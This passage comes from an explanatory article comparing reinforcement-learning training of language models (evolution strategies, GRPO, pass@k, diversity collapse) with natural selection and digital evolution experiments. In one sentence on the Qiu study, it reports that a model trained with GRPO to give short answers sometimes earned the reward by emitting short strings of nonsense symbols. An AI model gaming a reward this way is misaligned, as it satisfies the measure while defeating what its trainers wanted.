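As the number of copies grows, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the average reward of all the mutants around the current network. This gradient exists even when the reward itself jumps between right and wrong. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the smoothed gradient converges to the ordinary gradient as networks get larger, as long as σ shrinks faster than 1/√N. A mutation's length is about σ√N, so this condition keeps mutations within the small neighbourhood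 that the local slope describes. If σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, the update can grow without limit, even for some smooth functions.

This theorem describes the average over unlimited copies, but a real update uses a limited number. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting error for a reward surface with a constant slope. With n copies and N parameters, the update moves a distance α along the gradient, whatever the value of n, and about α√(N/n) at right angles to it. The two distances are equal when n is about N, so by this calculation a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 7 billion copies per update to keep the estimate no more than half noise.

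### Results on language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 copies. They trained all the parameters of seven Qwen and Llama models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The paper reports that earlier studies used 10,000 or more copies for networks of at most a few million parameters, although Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in the best-known of those studies at 1,440. Every method in the comparison evaluated the same total number of training examples. Evolution strategies outperformed PPO and GRPO on all seven models, raising accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO.

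*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on four tasks using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, again with 30 copies. The table gives its results after 300 updates, along with results for three of the seven models from the earlier study.

| Study and model | Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
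| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B | Countdown | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen 7B | Countdown | 31.2% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Qiu and colleagues, Llama 8B | Countdown | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Hoy and colleagues, Qwen 4B | Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues, Qwen 4B | Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 74.0% |
| Hoy and colleagues, Qwen 4B | Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |
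| Hoy and colleagues, Qwen 4B | Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 88.1% |

Evolution strategies have a much smaller advantage over GRPO in the second study, and it depends on how long training lasts. After 100 updates, they scored 68.1% in chemistry, well below GRPO. The two methods seem to reach similar accuracy on short reasoning tasks, but it is less certain that one is generally better.

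Sarkar and colleagues took the opposite approach and made very large populations practical. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each mutation of a weight matrix by multiplying two narrow matrices, often single columns. This takes much less memory and lets a graphics processor evaluate many mutants together. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that this shortcut increases sampling variance by only 0.098% for matrices 4,096 wide if the reward surface is locally flat. They also proposed a version that evaluates each mutation once instead of twice. Given the same training time, it beat the original in 11 of 14 settings, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and was never significantly worse.

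On Countdown, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model to 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. The choice of model helped EGGROLL, because RWKV-7 needs little memory per answer, which let EGGROLL generate 1,024 answers in parallel while GRPO generated 64. On Qwen models, the two methods performed about equally well. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, but GRPO needed too much memory to run on the same hardware, so there is no GRPO result to compare.

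Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576, and the smallest population gave far worse results than the large ones. The model trained with the largest population outperformed a Transformer of similar dimensions trained by plain stochastic gradient descent, but its training took about 180 times as much processor time.

### Why thirty mutations can be enough

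The estimate of 7 billion copies assumes that the update has to point mostly along the gradient. Dailey and colleagues show that it does not. Moving sideways lowers the reward only if the surface curves downward in that direction, so they add curvature to their calculation:

expected gain = gain from moving uphill − α² × total curvature ÷ (2n)

Once n is large enough to make the second term small, more copies bring almost no further gain. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 copies. With that many copies, the update moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does uphill. It still improves the reward because nearly all of the sideways movement leaves the reward unchanged.

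Other studies point to the same kind of surface. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that training a pretrained model within a space of far fewer dimensions can work as well as training all its parameters. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that a small set of strongly curved directions accounts for most of the improvement. *Neural Thickets* (2026) adds that many different sets of changes improve performance on a task, so a random mutation is more likely to include some of them. Pretraining may be why small populations are enough, which would fit EGGROLL's need for large ones when training from scratch. But Dailey and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 60,000 parameters from random weights using only 16 copies, so pretraining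 cannot be the whole explanation.

The number of mutated copies needed also depends on how the reward is set up. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) examines why some studies succeed with a single mutated copy and others need about 30. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, two copies often get the same number right. Their normalized scores are then zero, so the update doesn't change the network. A reward based on the probability of the correct text rarely produces ties. Cho and Han conclude that, for models already fairly good at a task, very small populations can fail as a side effect of scoring and normalization.

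A network can keep improving even when all its mutants perform worse than it does, which is the paradox in the title of Dailey and colleagues' paper. For much of the Sudoku training, none of the 30 mutated copies scored as well as their parent. In billions of dimensions, all mutations have almost the same length, so curvature lowers their rewards by a similar amount. Subtracting the average reward removes this shared loss and leaves the differences due to the slope. Dailey and colleagues tested this by measuring 300 mutations at several sizes. The directions that did best at small sizes, where some mutants beat the parent, also tended to do best at large sizes, where none did.

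Smaller mutations produced better mutants, but learning was slower because random fluctuations in the score obscured the differences between the mutants. Following only the best of the 30 mutations, scaled down to the length of a normal update, worked less well than averaging all of them.

If every mutant in an asexual lineage is worse than its parent, natural selection can at best preserve the parent. Evolution strategies can still improve in this situation because a computer combines information from all the mutants into a new network that was not one of them.

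The sideways movement still carries the weights far from where they started. Hoy and colleagues show that it behaves like a random walk, with a squared distance of α²TN/n after T updates. For their first task this predicts a distance of about 87, which is what they measured, while GRPO moved the weights by 1. The two methods changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Yet networks partway between the two solutions performed about as well on the tasks, as one would expect if most of the difference between the solutions had no effect on performance.

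It can affect other abilities, however. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also found significant forgetting, which they attributed to the much larger changes that evolution strategies made to the weights. But when Qiu and colleagues trained a model only to give short answers, evolution strategies changed its outputs less than GRPO did. With GRPO, the model sometimes earned the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, which it never did with evolution strategies.

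## What changes when one network produces every behaviour?

The same weights produce all of a language model's answers, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of the others. Dark insects, by contrast, can multiply without changing how fast pale ones breed. This difference is the main way the correspondence between training and selection fails. As a result, training can make a bad answer more common, but it can also improve a model on problems it wasn't trained on.

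### How an update to one output moves another

Let π(b) be the probability of output b and A(b) its advantage. The effect of policy-gradient training on another output, a, follows in three steps:

1. For each output b, calculate g(b), the list of slopes of the logarithm of π(b), with one slope per parameter.
2. The policy gradient moves the parameters at a rate equal to the sum of π(b) × A(b) × g(b) over all outputs. An output therefore contributes more if the model produces it often or if its reward is far from the average.
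3. As the parameters move, the logarithm of π(a) changes at a rate equal to the dot product of g(a) with that movement. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.)

Combining these steps gives the coupling formula:

growth rate of a = sum over all outputs b of K(a,b) × π(b) × A(b)

The growth rate of a is the rate of change of its probability divided by that probability. K(a,b), the dot product of g(a) and g(b), measures how much an update to b also moves a. It is positive if the same weight changes raise both outputs, and negative if raising one lowers the other.

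Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) show in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that, if the learning rate is small, an update on a single sampled answer changes the log-probability of any answer to any problem by about the learning rate times K times the sampled answer's advantage. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already worked out how a basic policy-gradient update changes a network's choices in other situations.

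Under the replicator equation, the growth rate of a is simply A(a). For the coupling formula to give that result whatever the rewards are, K must have one particular form, apart from a common factor that changes only the speed:

- K(a,b) = −1 for any two different outputs
- K(a,a) = 1 ÷ π(a) − 1 for an output with itself

The −1 terms then cancel, because advantages average zero, and only A(a) remains. This requires that when one output gains probability, every other output loses the same proportion of its own, as happens to the other types in a population when one type gains. A policy with only two outputs always meets this condition, though its speed varies. A softmax policy with a separate score for each output meets it when all the outputs are equally likely, and otherwise needs the natural gradient. The softmax equation that Hennes and colleagues compare with the replicator equation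 is the special case of the coupling formula in which outputs share no parameters.

A language model cannot meet the condition for all its answers. The replicator equation lets every answer grow at its own rate, which requires a number of adjustable parameters at least one fewer than the number of answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible three-token answers than there are weights in any existing model.

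### An example in which the worst action grows

Suppose a learner has three actions and only one parameter, which raises the scores of actions 1 and 2 together and leaves the score of action 3 alone. If the actions have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and rewards 1, 0 and 0.4, the average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Growth rate, replicator equation | Growth rate, shared parameter |
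|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.54 | +0.54 | +0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.46 | +0.0096 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.0144 |

Raising the parameter by a small amount raises the log-probabilities of actions 1 and 2 by 0.4 times that amount and lowers that of action 3 by 0.6 times. K is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between actions 1 and 2, and also between action 2 and itself. Between actions 2 and 3 it is 0.4 × −0.6 = −0.24. The growth rate of action 2 has three parts:

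- from action 1: 0.16 × 0.3 × 0.54 = +0.0259
- from action 2 itself: 0.16 × 0.3 × −0.46 = −0.0221
- from action 3: −0.24 × 0.4 × −0.06 = +0.0058

The total is +0.0096. Action 2 earns no reward, but its probability rises because the learner cannot favour action 1 without also favouring action 2, and their average reward of 0.5 is higher than action 3's 0.4. If training continues, the probabilities of actions 1 and 2 approach 50% each and the average reward approaches 0.5. Under the replicator equation, action 1's probability and the average reward would both approach 1.

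The natural gradient does not help here because, with one parameter, it can change only the speed, and action 2 would still grow at a rate of 0.04. The learner has to be able to tell the two actions apart. If each action also had its own score, those scores alone would make action 2 shrink at a rate of 0.136. Action 2 would then grow only if the shared parameter moved the scores nearly four times as strongly as the separate ones did.

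Something similar happens with linked genes in biology, where a harmful allele can spread because it sits close to a helpful one on the same chromosome. But linked alleles spread together because the same organisms carry both. Actions 1 and 2 are alternatives that never occur together, yet the success of one still raises the probability of the other. In a population with fixed fitnesses, the success of one type never makes a competing type more common.

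When one network produces every behaviour, training it on one problem can improve its answers to others as well as worsen them. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in sequence on three mathematics problems from a pool of 28. They sampled 16 answers to each problem in the pool before and after training. The number of correct answers rose from 37 to 128 out of 448. The three practised problems could account for at most 48 of the 91 extra correct answers, so at least 43 came from problems the model had not practised.

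*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the harmful side with an agent that learns to act in one room and then moves to another. A learner that represented the two rooms with entirely separate features still performed well in the first room while it learned the second. When a neural network represented both rooms, learning the second interfered with what the agent had learned in the first.

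### Which parameter, and which step, earned the reward?

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a system were responsible for a result. *Backpropagation* solves much of this problem for neural networks by working backwards from the output to calculate the slope for every weight. A single answer can therefore change each weight in a different direction and by a different amount. For example, if a right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and its log-probability has a slope of 0.2 for one weight and −0.1 for another, the update raises the first weight by 0.35 and lowers the second by 0.17, each multiplied by the learning rate.

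An organism's number of offspring reflects the combined effect of its whole genome. If an organism carries a helpful mutation and a slightly harmful one, its offspring can inherit both. Selection can separate the two only across many organisms, some of which carry one mutation without the other. Sexual reproduction speeds this up by producing new combinations. Evolution strategies have the same limitation, because each mutated copy of a network gets a single score for billions of simultaneous changes.

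Backpropagation solves only part of the problem. In RLVR the reward is also one number for a whole answer, which may contain hundreds of steps. The gradient shows how to change each weight to make that answer more likely, but it doesn't identify which steps made the answer right, so a useless or mistaken step in a successful answer gets the same credit as the others.

GRPO partly corrects this by comparing answers. Suppose that, among the eight answers to "17 × 24", a mistaken step appears in one right answer and five wrong ones. The advantages of those six answers add up to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so training discourages the step even though one right answer contained it. In general, GRPO favours a step if it is more common among the right answers than among the wrong ones. Similarly, selection spreads an allele if its carriers do better than average.

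Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this with a small language model trained from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. They knew all the valid rules, so a program could check every step. They compared GRPO with *rejection fine-tuning*, which discards the wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the right ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stalled, and most of the shortcuts it taught the model were invalid. GRPO produced fewer invalid shortcuts and more valid ones.

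Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failures. This is plausible, but the effect must come from noise or from repeated steps on old samples. For one prompt and one small step on fresh samples, the two methods move the model in the same direction on average, because subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient.

### Does training only reweight what a model could already do?

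Without mutation, selection can change only the shares of types that already exist. Some researchers think RLVR has the same limit, and only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k attempts. If p is 2%, that chance is 99% with 256 attempts.

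Pass@1 and pass@256 can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When they ran the training themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1%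 to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

They also tested other explanations:

- **Lucky guesses.** They read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.
- **The choice of algorithm.** Six RL methods gave similar results. In each case the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.
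- **Less random output.** Training makes a model's answers less varied. Sampling from the trained model more randomly, to match the base model's variety, closed only part of the gap.

A model trained instead on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, unlike such imitation, stays within the base model's abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports their conclusion about RLVR on easier problems. It examined 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

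A softmax model gives every possible answer some probability, so training can only change how likely each answer is. A new ability can therefore only mean one that was too unlikely to appear in practice before training. Several studies have found such cases.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement, because no answer ever earned a reward. They then tried giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

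In the string-rewriting experiment, the harder problems needed more steps than would fit in the 256 tokens the model could write. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, if the rules allowed "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model could turn "bae" straight into "a".

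Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify logic circuits. Out of 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts after RL, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. The length limit made these problems hard, so the results show that RL can produce a new and shorter method, but the original model might have solved them with more room to write.

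Other evidence is more limited. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model to solve mazes shown as images. The base model never solved the more complex mazes in 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of those with two turns. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to show what a base model cannot do.

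Longer training also leaves it unclear whether RL gives a model new abilities. Nvidia's developers trained their ProRL models with unusually long RL, using measures to keep the answers varied, and argued that this expanded what the models could do. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested one of these models on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. It solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Two identical models would also differ on some questions by chance, but with about as many gains as losses.

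On one hard graph-colouring task, a ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time with a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, the ProRL model still did better than the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

Both sides of this dispute can be right, because answers are made of steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. The model then produces a complete solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model produces a complete solution 12% of the time. Training has only reweighted steps the model could already take, but the model now finds an answer that no realistic amount of sampling would have found before. This improvement depends on shared weights, which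 let a step learned in one answer improve every answer that uses it. A one-in-a-million type in a population gets no such help from the success of other types.

The effect of RL therefore depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to solve problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both. During RL, the models that knew one strategy improved only on the kind of problem it suited, while the model that knew both quickly learned which to use for each kind. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but mainly raised pass@1 when the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions.

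RL also needs at least one success, because the model learns nothing from a GRPO group whose answers are all wrong or all right. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the model a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability before each of three rounds of RL. Across five models, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions introduced variation from outside, as immigrants do in a population, so the result does not show that RL alone could have made the same progress.

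### Selection without enough new variation

In living populations, mutation replaces the variation that selection removes, but in standard RLVR the only source of variation is the model's own sampling. As training makes some answers more likely, the model samples fewer alternatives, so there is less variation for the next update to act on.

This affects right answers too, because they all earn the same reward. For *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues built five sets of problems that have many right answers, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. This chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons after they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three RL methods.

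All 1,024 of the answers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave to the colouring problems were right, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Without a version of the model from before RL to compare, this does not show that RL caused the lack of variety.

Even when right answers earn equal rewards, chance can start an imbalance between them. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a toy policy with 300 possible answers, including two groups of right answers with equal rewards. Each update used 8, 16 or 32 samples. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that it would appear less than once per update on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered in the next 200 updates.

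*Genetic drift* is the random change in each type's share of a finite population, and it can eliminate a type that is as fit as its rivals. Drift has no preferred direction, whereas the softmax policy gradient widens the lead of the more common of two equally good options, as the proof by Barzdukas and colleagues shows. Chance may therefore determine which solution becomes dominant.

If a shortage of variation is the problem, adding variation should help. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, tested this in training that had no correct answers to check against. The model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, which makes the loss of alternatives especially likely. They added a reward for novel reasoning, a bonus for randomness in the choice of tokens, and a looser limit on how fast rare answers could gain probability. They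 trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME and tested it on the 2025 one:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote only | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| Majority vote and novelty reward | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Majority vote, randomness bonus and looser limit | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| All of these | 17.1% | 42.0% |

Majority voting alone made the model worse on both measures, and either remedy reversed the loss. d'Aliberti and colleagues similarly raised both accuracy and variety by storing one example of each correct solution the model found and continuing to train on all of them equally.

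### Lost solutions can remain in the network

When a type dies out, its genes are gone. A solution that a network no longer produces may still be within its abilities. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this with Countdown puzzles, for which a program can list every valid solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles at several stages:

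| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. The range widened partly because the untrained model rarely followed the required format. The narrowing occurred mostly at the start of an answer. Between steps 50 and 275, the loss of probability per token was 16 times as large before the first arithmetic operation as after it.

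Zhou and Li then supplied the opening, meaning the first number and operation, of a solution the model seldom tried. The late model completed such solutions 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose the opening itself. The model from step 50 completed them only 11.3% of the time when given the same kind of opening. Training had therefore made the model better at carrying out these solutions but less likely to begin them. A population cannot change this way, because selection against a type does not improve the few members that remain.

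Blending the weights of the late model's last layers with those from step 50 also recovered some of the lost variety, raising the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. On longer mathematics problems, the loss of variety was still largest at the start, but the models also had more trouble completing the alternatives.

### Losses on problems outside training

Selection without new variation explains how one answer displaces another answer to the same prompt, but not why a model gets worse at problems it never trained on. If each prompt had its own separate scores, answers to a test problem would never compete for reward during training, and their probabilities would stay the same. Yet Yue and colleagues found that trained models did worse on separate test benchmarks when allowed many attempts at each problem. Those losses must have come through the weights that all prompts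 share.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for this effect by collecting answers from a base model and tracking how likely the correct ones remained during GRPO training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training continued, the updates increasingly affected answers outside the current batch, and the base model's correct answers became less likely. After about 300 steps, pass@256 on four test benchmarks fell below the base model's level.

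They call this *negative interference*, and argue that problems the model already solves often supply most of the learning signal and make solutions to the other problems less likely. But the answers they tracked were responses to training problems, so part of the decline could be ordinary competition between answers to the same problem. They also found that pass@128 fell most when correct test answers lost the most probability, which is nearly true by definition because pass@128 depends on that probability.

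Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, show that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. It became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

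Most of the updates could do little to raise pass@256. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further practice on that problem cannot extend what the model can solve, though it still changes the shared weights. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on the hard benchmarks rose above the base model's. Unlike GRPO, their method can learn from such problems because it gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, which can move probability away from failed attempts. Training on problems with higher initial success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate.

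## How does repeated selection build complex structure?

Rewarding a language model for mastering the parts of a long solution can teach it to produce the whole solution, even if it would almost never have done so before training. Natural selection builds complex organs in a similar way. Each generation starts from what earlier generations kept, so a lineage can accumulate many small improvements that would almost never appear together by chance. Biologists call this *cumulative selection*.

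### Credit for partial matches

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins illustrated cumulative selection with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, and if each can be one of 26 capital letters or a space, there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. A computer generating ten million random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^25 of them.

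Dawkins's program started with a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, and chose the copy that most resembled the target line. It then repeated the process with that copy. In one run it reached the full line in 43 generations.

An even simpler search shows why so few attempts are needed. Suppose we change one random character at a time to a different random symbol, and keep the change unless it makes the match worse. If k characters are still wrong, the chance of correcting one is k/28 × 1/26, so the next correction takes 728/k attempts on average. If all 28 characters start out wrong, matching the whole line takes about 2,900 attempts on average.

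Dawkins warned that the example's fixed target is misleading, because evolution has no distant goal. The example also gives credit for every correct letter. If only complete words earned credit, the search would have to find METHINKS among 27^8 combinations, or about 280 billion. If only the complete line earned credit, selection would have nothing to preserve until the line appeared, and the search would be as slow as random typing. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on the largest step that must be completed without partial credit, and much less on the length of the line.

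### Digital organisms

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested the importance of intermediate steps with Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs. Each program's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Copying errors change, add or delete instructions, and the programs compete for the energy they need to run. There is no target genome, and a program's success depends on how fast it copies itself.

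Programs could get more energy by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The simplest functions doubled the energy supply, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic operation in the instruction set was NAND, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement.

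Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. The researchers varied which functions earned energy:

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried an average of 21.5 million genomes, compared with 12.2 million in the first row. The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. Evolving EQU therefore required some useful intermediate functions, but no particular one.

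In one closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. A single mutation had completed the function, but 22 of the 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler functions.

Fitness sometimes fell on the way to EQU. The researchers traced this program's ancestry through 111 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Step 110 disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that genome. Step 111 then produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the new program, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for it. A harmful mutation was also necessary in two more of the 23 populations that evolved EQU.

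A search that rejected every harmful change might have found other routes, but it could not have followed these. A population can follow them because a few carriers of a harmful mutation may reproduce before selection removes them.

In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, complex functions evolved only when simpler ones were useful. One could object that the researchers made success likely by rewarding intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues reply that the theory of evolution requires such steps, and their result supports this. The experiment cannot show how often nature provides them. Reinforcement learning also requires useful intermediate steps. For example, a Qwen model learned a set of programming puzzles only after Sun and colleagues gave it partial credit.

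### Changing goals and modular structure

Many biological systems are *modular*, meaning their parts have many internal connections and few connections to each other. Simulated evolution often produces non-modular designs instead, because a non-modular design that works is as fit as a modular one.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that switching between goals could make evolved circuits modular. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to detect whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W. The other replaced "and" with "or". Under a single fixed goal, the circuits were usually not modular. When the goal switched back and forth, they developed separate modules for the two comparisons common to both goals, and could adapt to each switch with a few mutations.

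A network with only two weights shows why this can happen. Suppose its output is a × (first input) + b × (second input). The first goal is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 1, which requires a + b = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, including a = b = 0.5. The second goal is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, which requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both, and the output then does not depend on the second input. Starting from a = b = 0.5, the shortest path to weights that meet the second goal ends at this solution.

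*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses an exactly solvable model to explain why modules appear so quickly in such simulations. The model also suggests why evolution can be much faster under changing goals than under a constant goal, although the population has to keep readjusting.

This works only if the goals share subproblems. *Facilitated Variation* (2008) examined genomes that had evolved under such goals and found positions where a small mutation changed one module a lot and had little effect on the others. More of the genomes' possible mutations were therefore useful, but only for new goals related to the old ones.

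Changing goals are unlikely to explain all the modules in living things. Bacteria that live in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria in stable environments. But the gene network that lays out the segments of an insect's body is also a robust module, and its task does not keep changing. Another possible cause is that connections take resources to build and maintain, which favours networks with fewer of them.

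### Gene networks that generalise

Genes raise and lower one another's activity, and biologists call these interactions a *gene regulatory network*. One connection in the network can affect many traits, much as one weight in a language model affects many answers. Selection in one environment can therefore change which traits future mutations are likely to produce.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, asked whether selection could prepare a network for environments it had not evolved in. Selection cannot favour a trait for a benefit that has not yet occurred, so any such preparation must be a side effect of something that helps now. The problem resembles *generalisation* in machine learning, where a model trained on some examples has to handle new ones. A model *overfits* when it memorises accidental details of its training examples, which may make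 it do worse on new ones.

In their simulation, a network turned an initial pattern of gene activity into an adult form. The researchers defined 16 insect-like target forms. Each had four parts, such as front wings, and each part had two working versions. The population evolved towards only three of these targets, which alternated as the environment changed. The researchers then gave the evolved networks random starting patterns and recorded the resulting adult forms.

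| Conditions during evolution | Forms the network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| New target every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| New target every 40,000 generations | The three targets and, less often, three other forms from the set of 16 |
| New target every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the targets | Still mostly the three targets, but new forms more often |
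| New target every 20,000 generations, with a cost for strong connections | Similar to the results with noise |
| New target every 20,000 generations, with a cost for each connection | All 16 forms |

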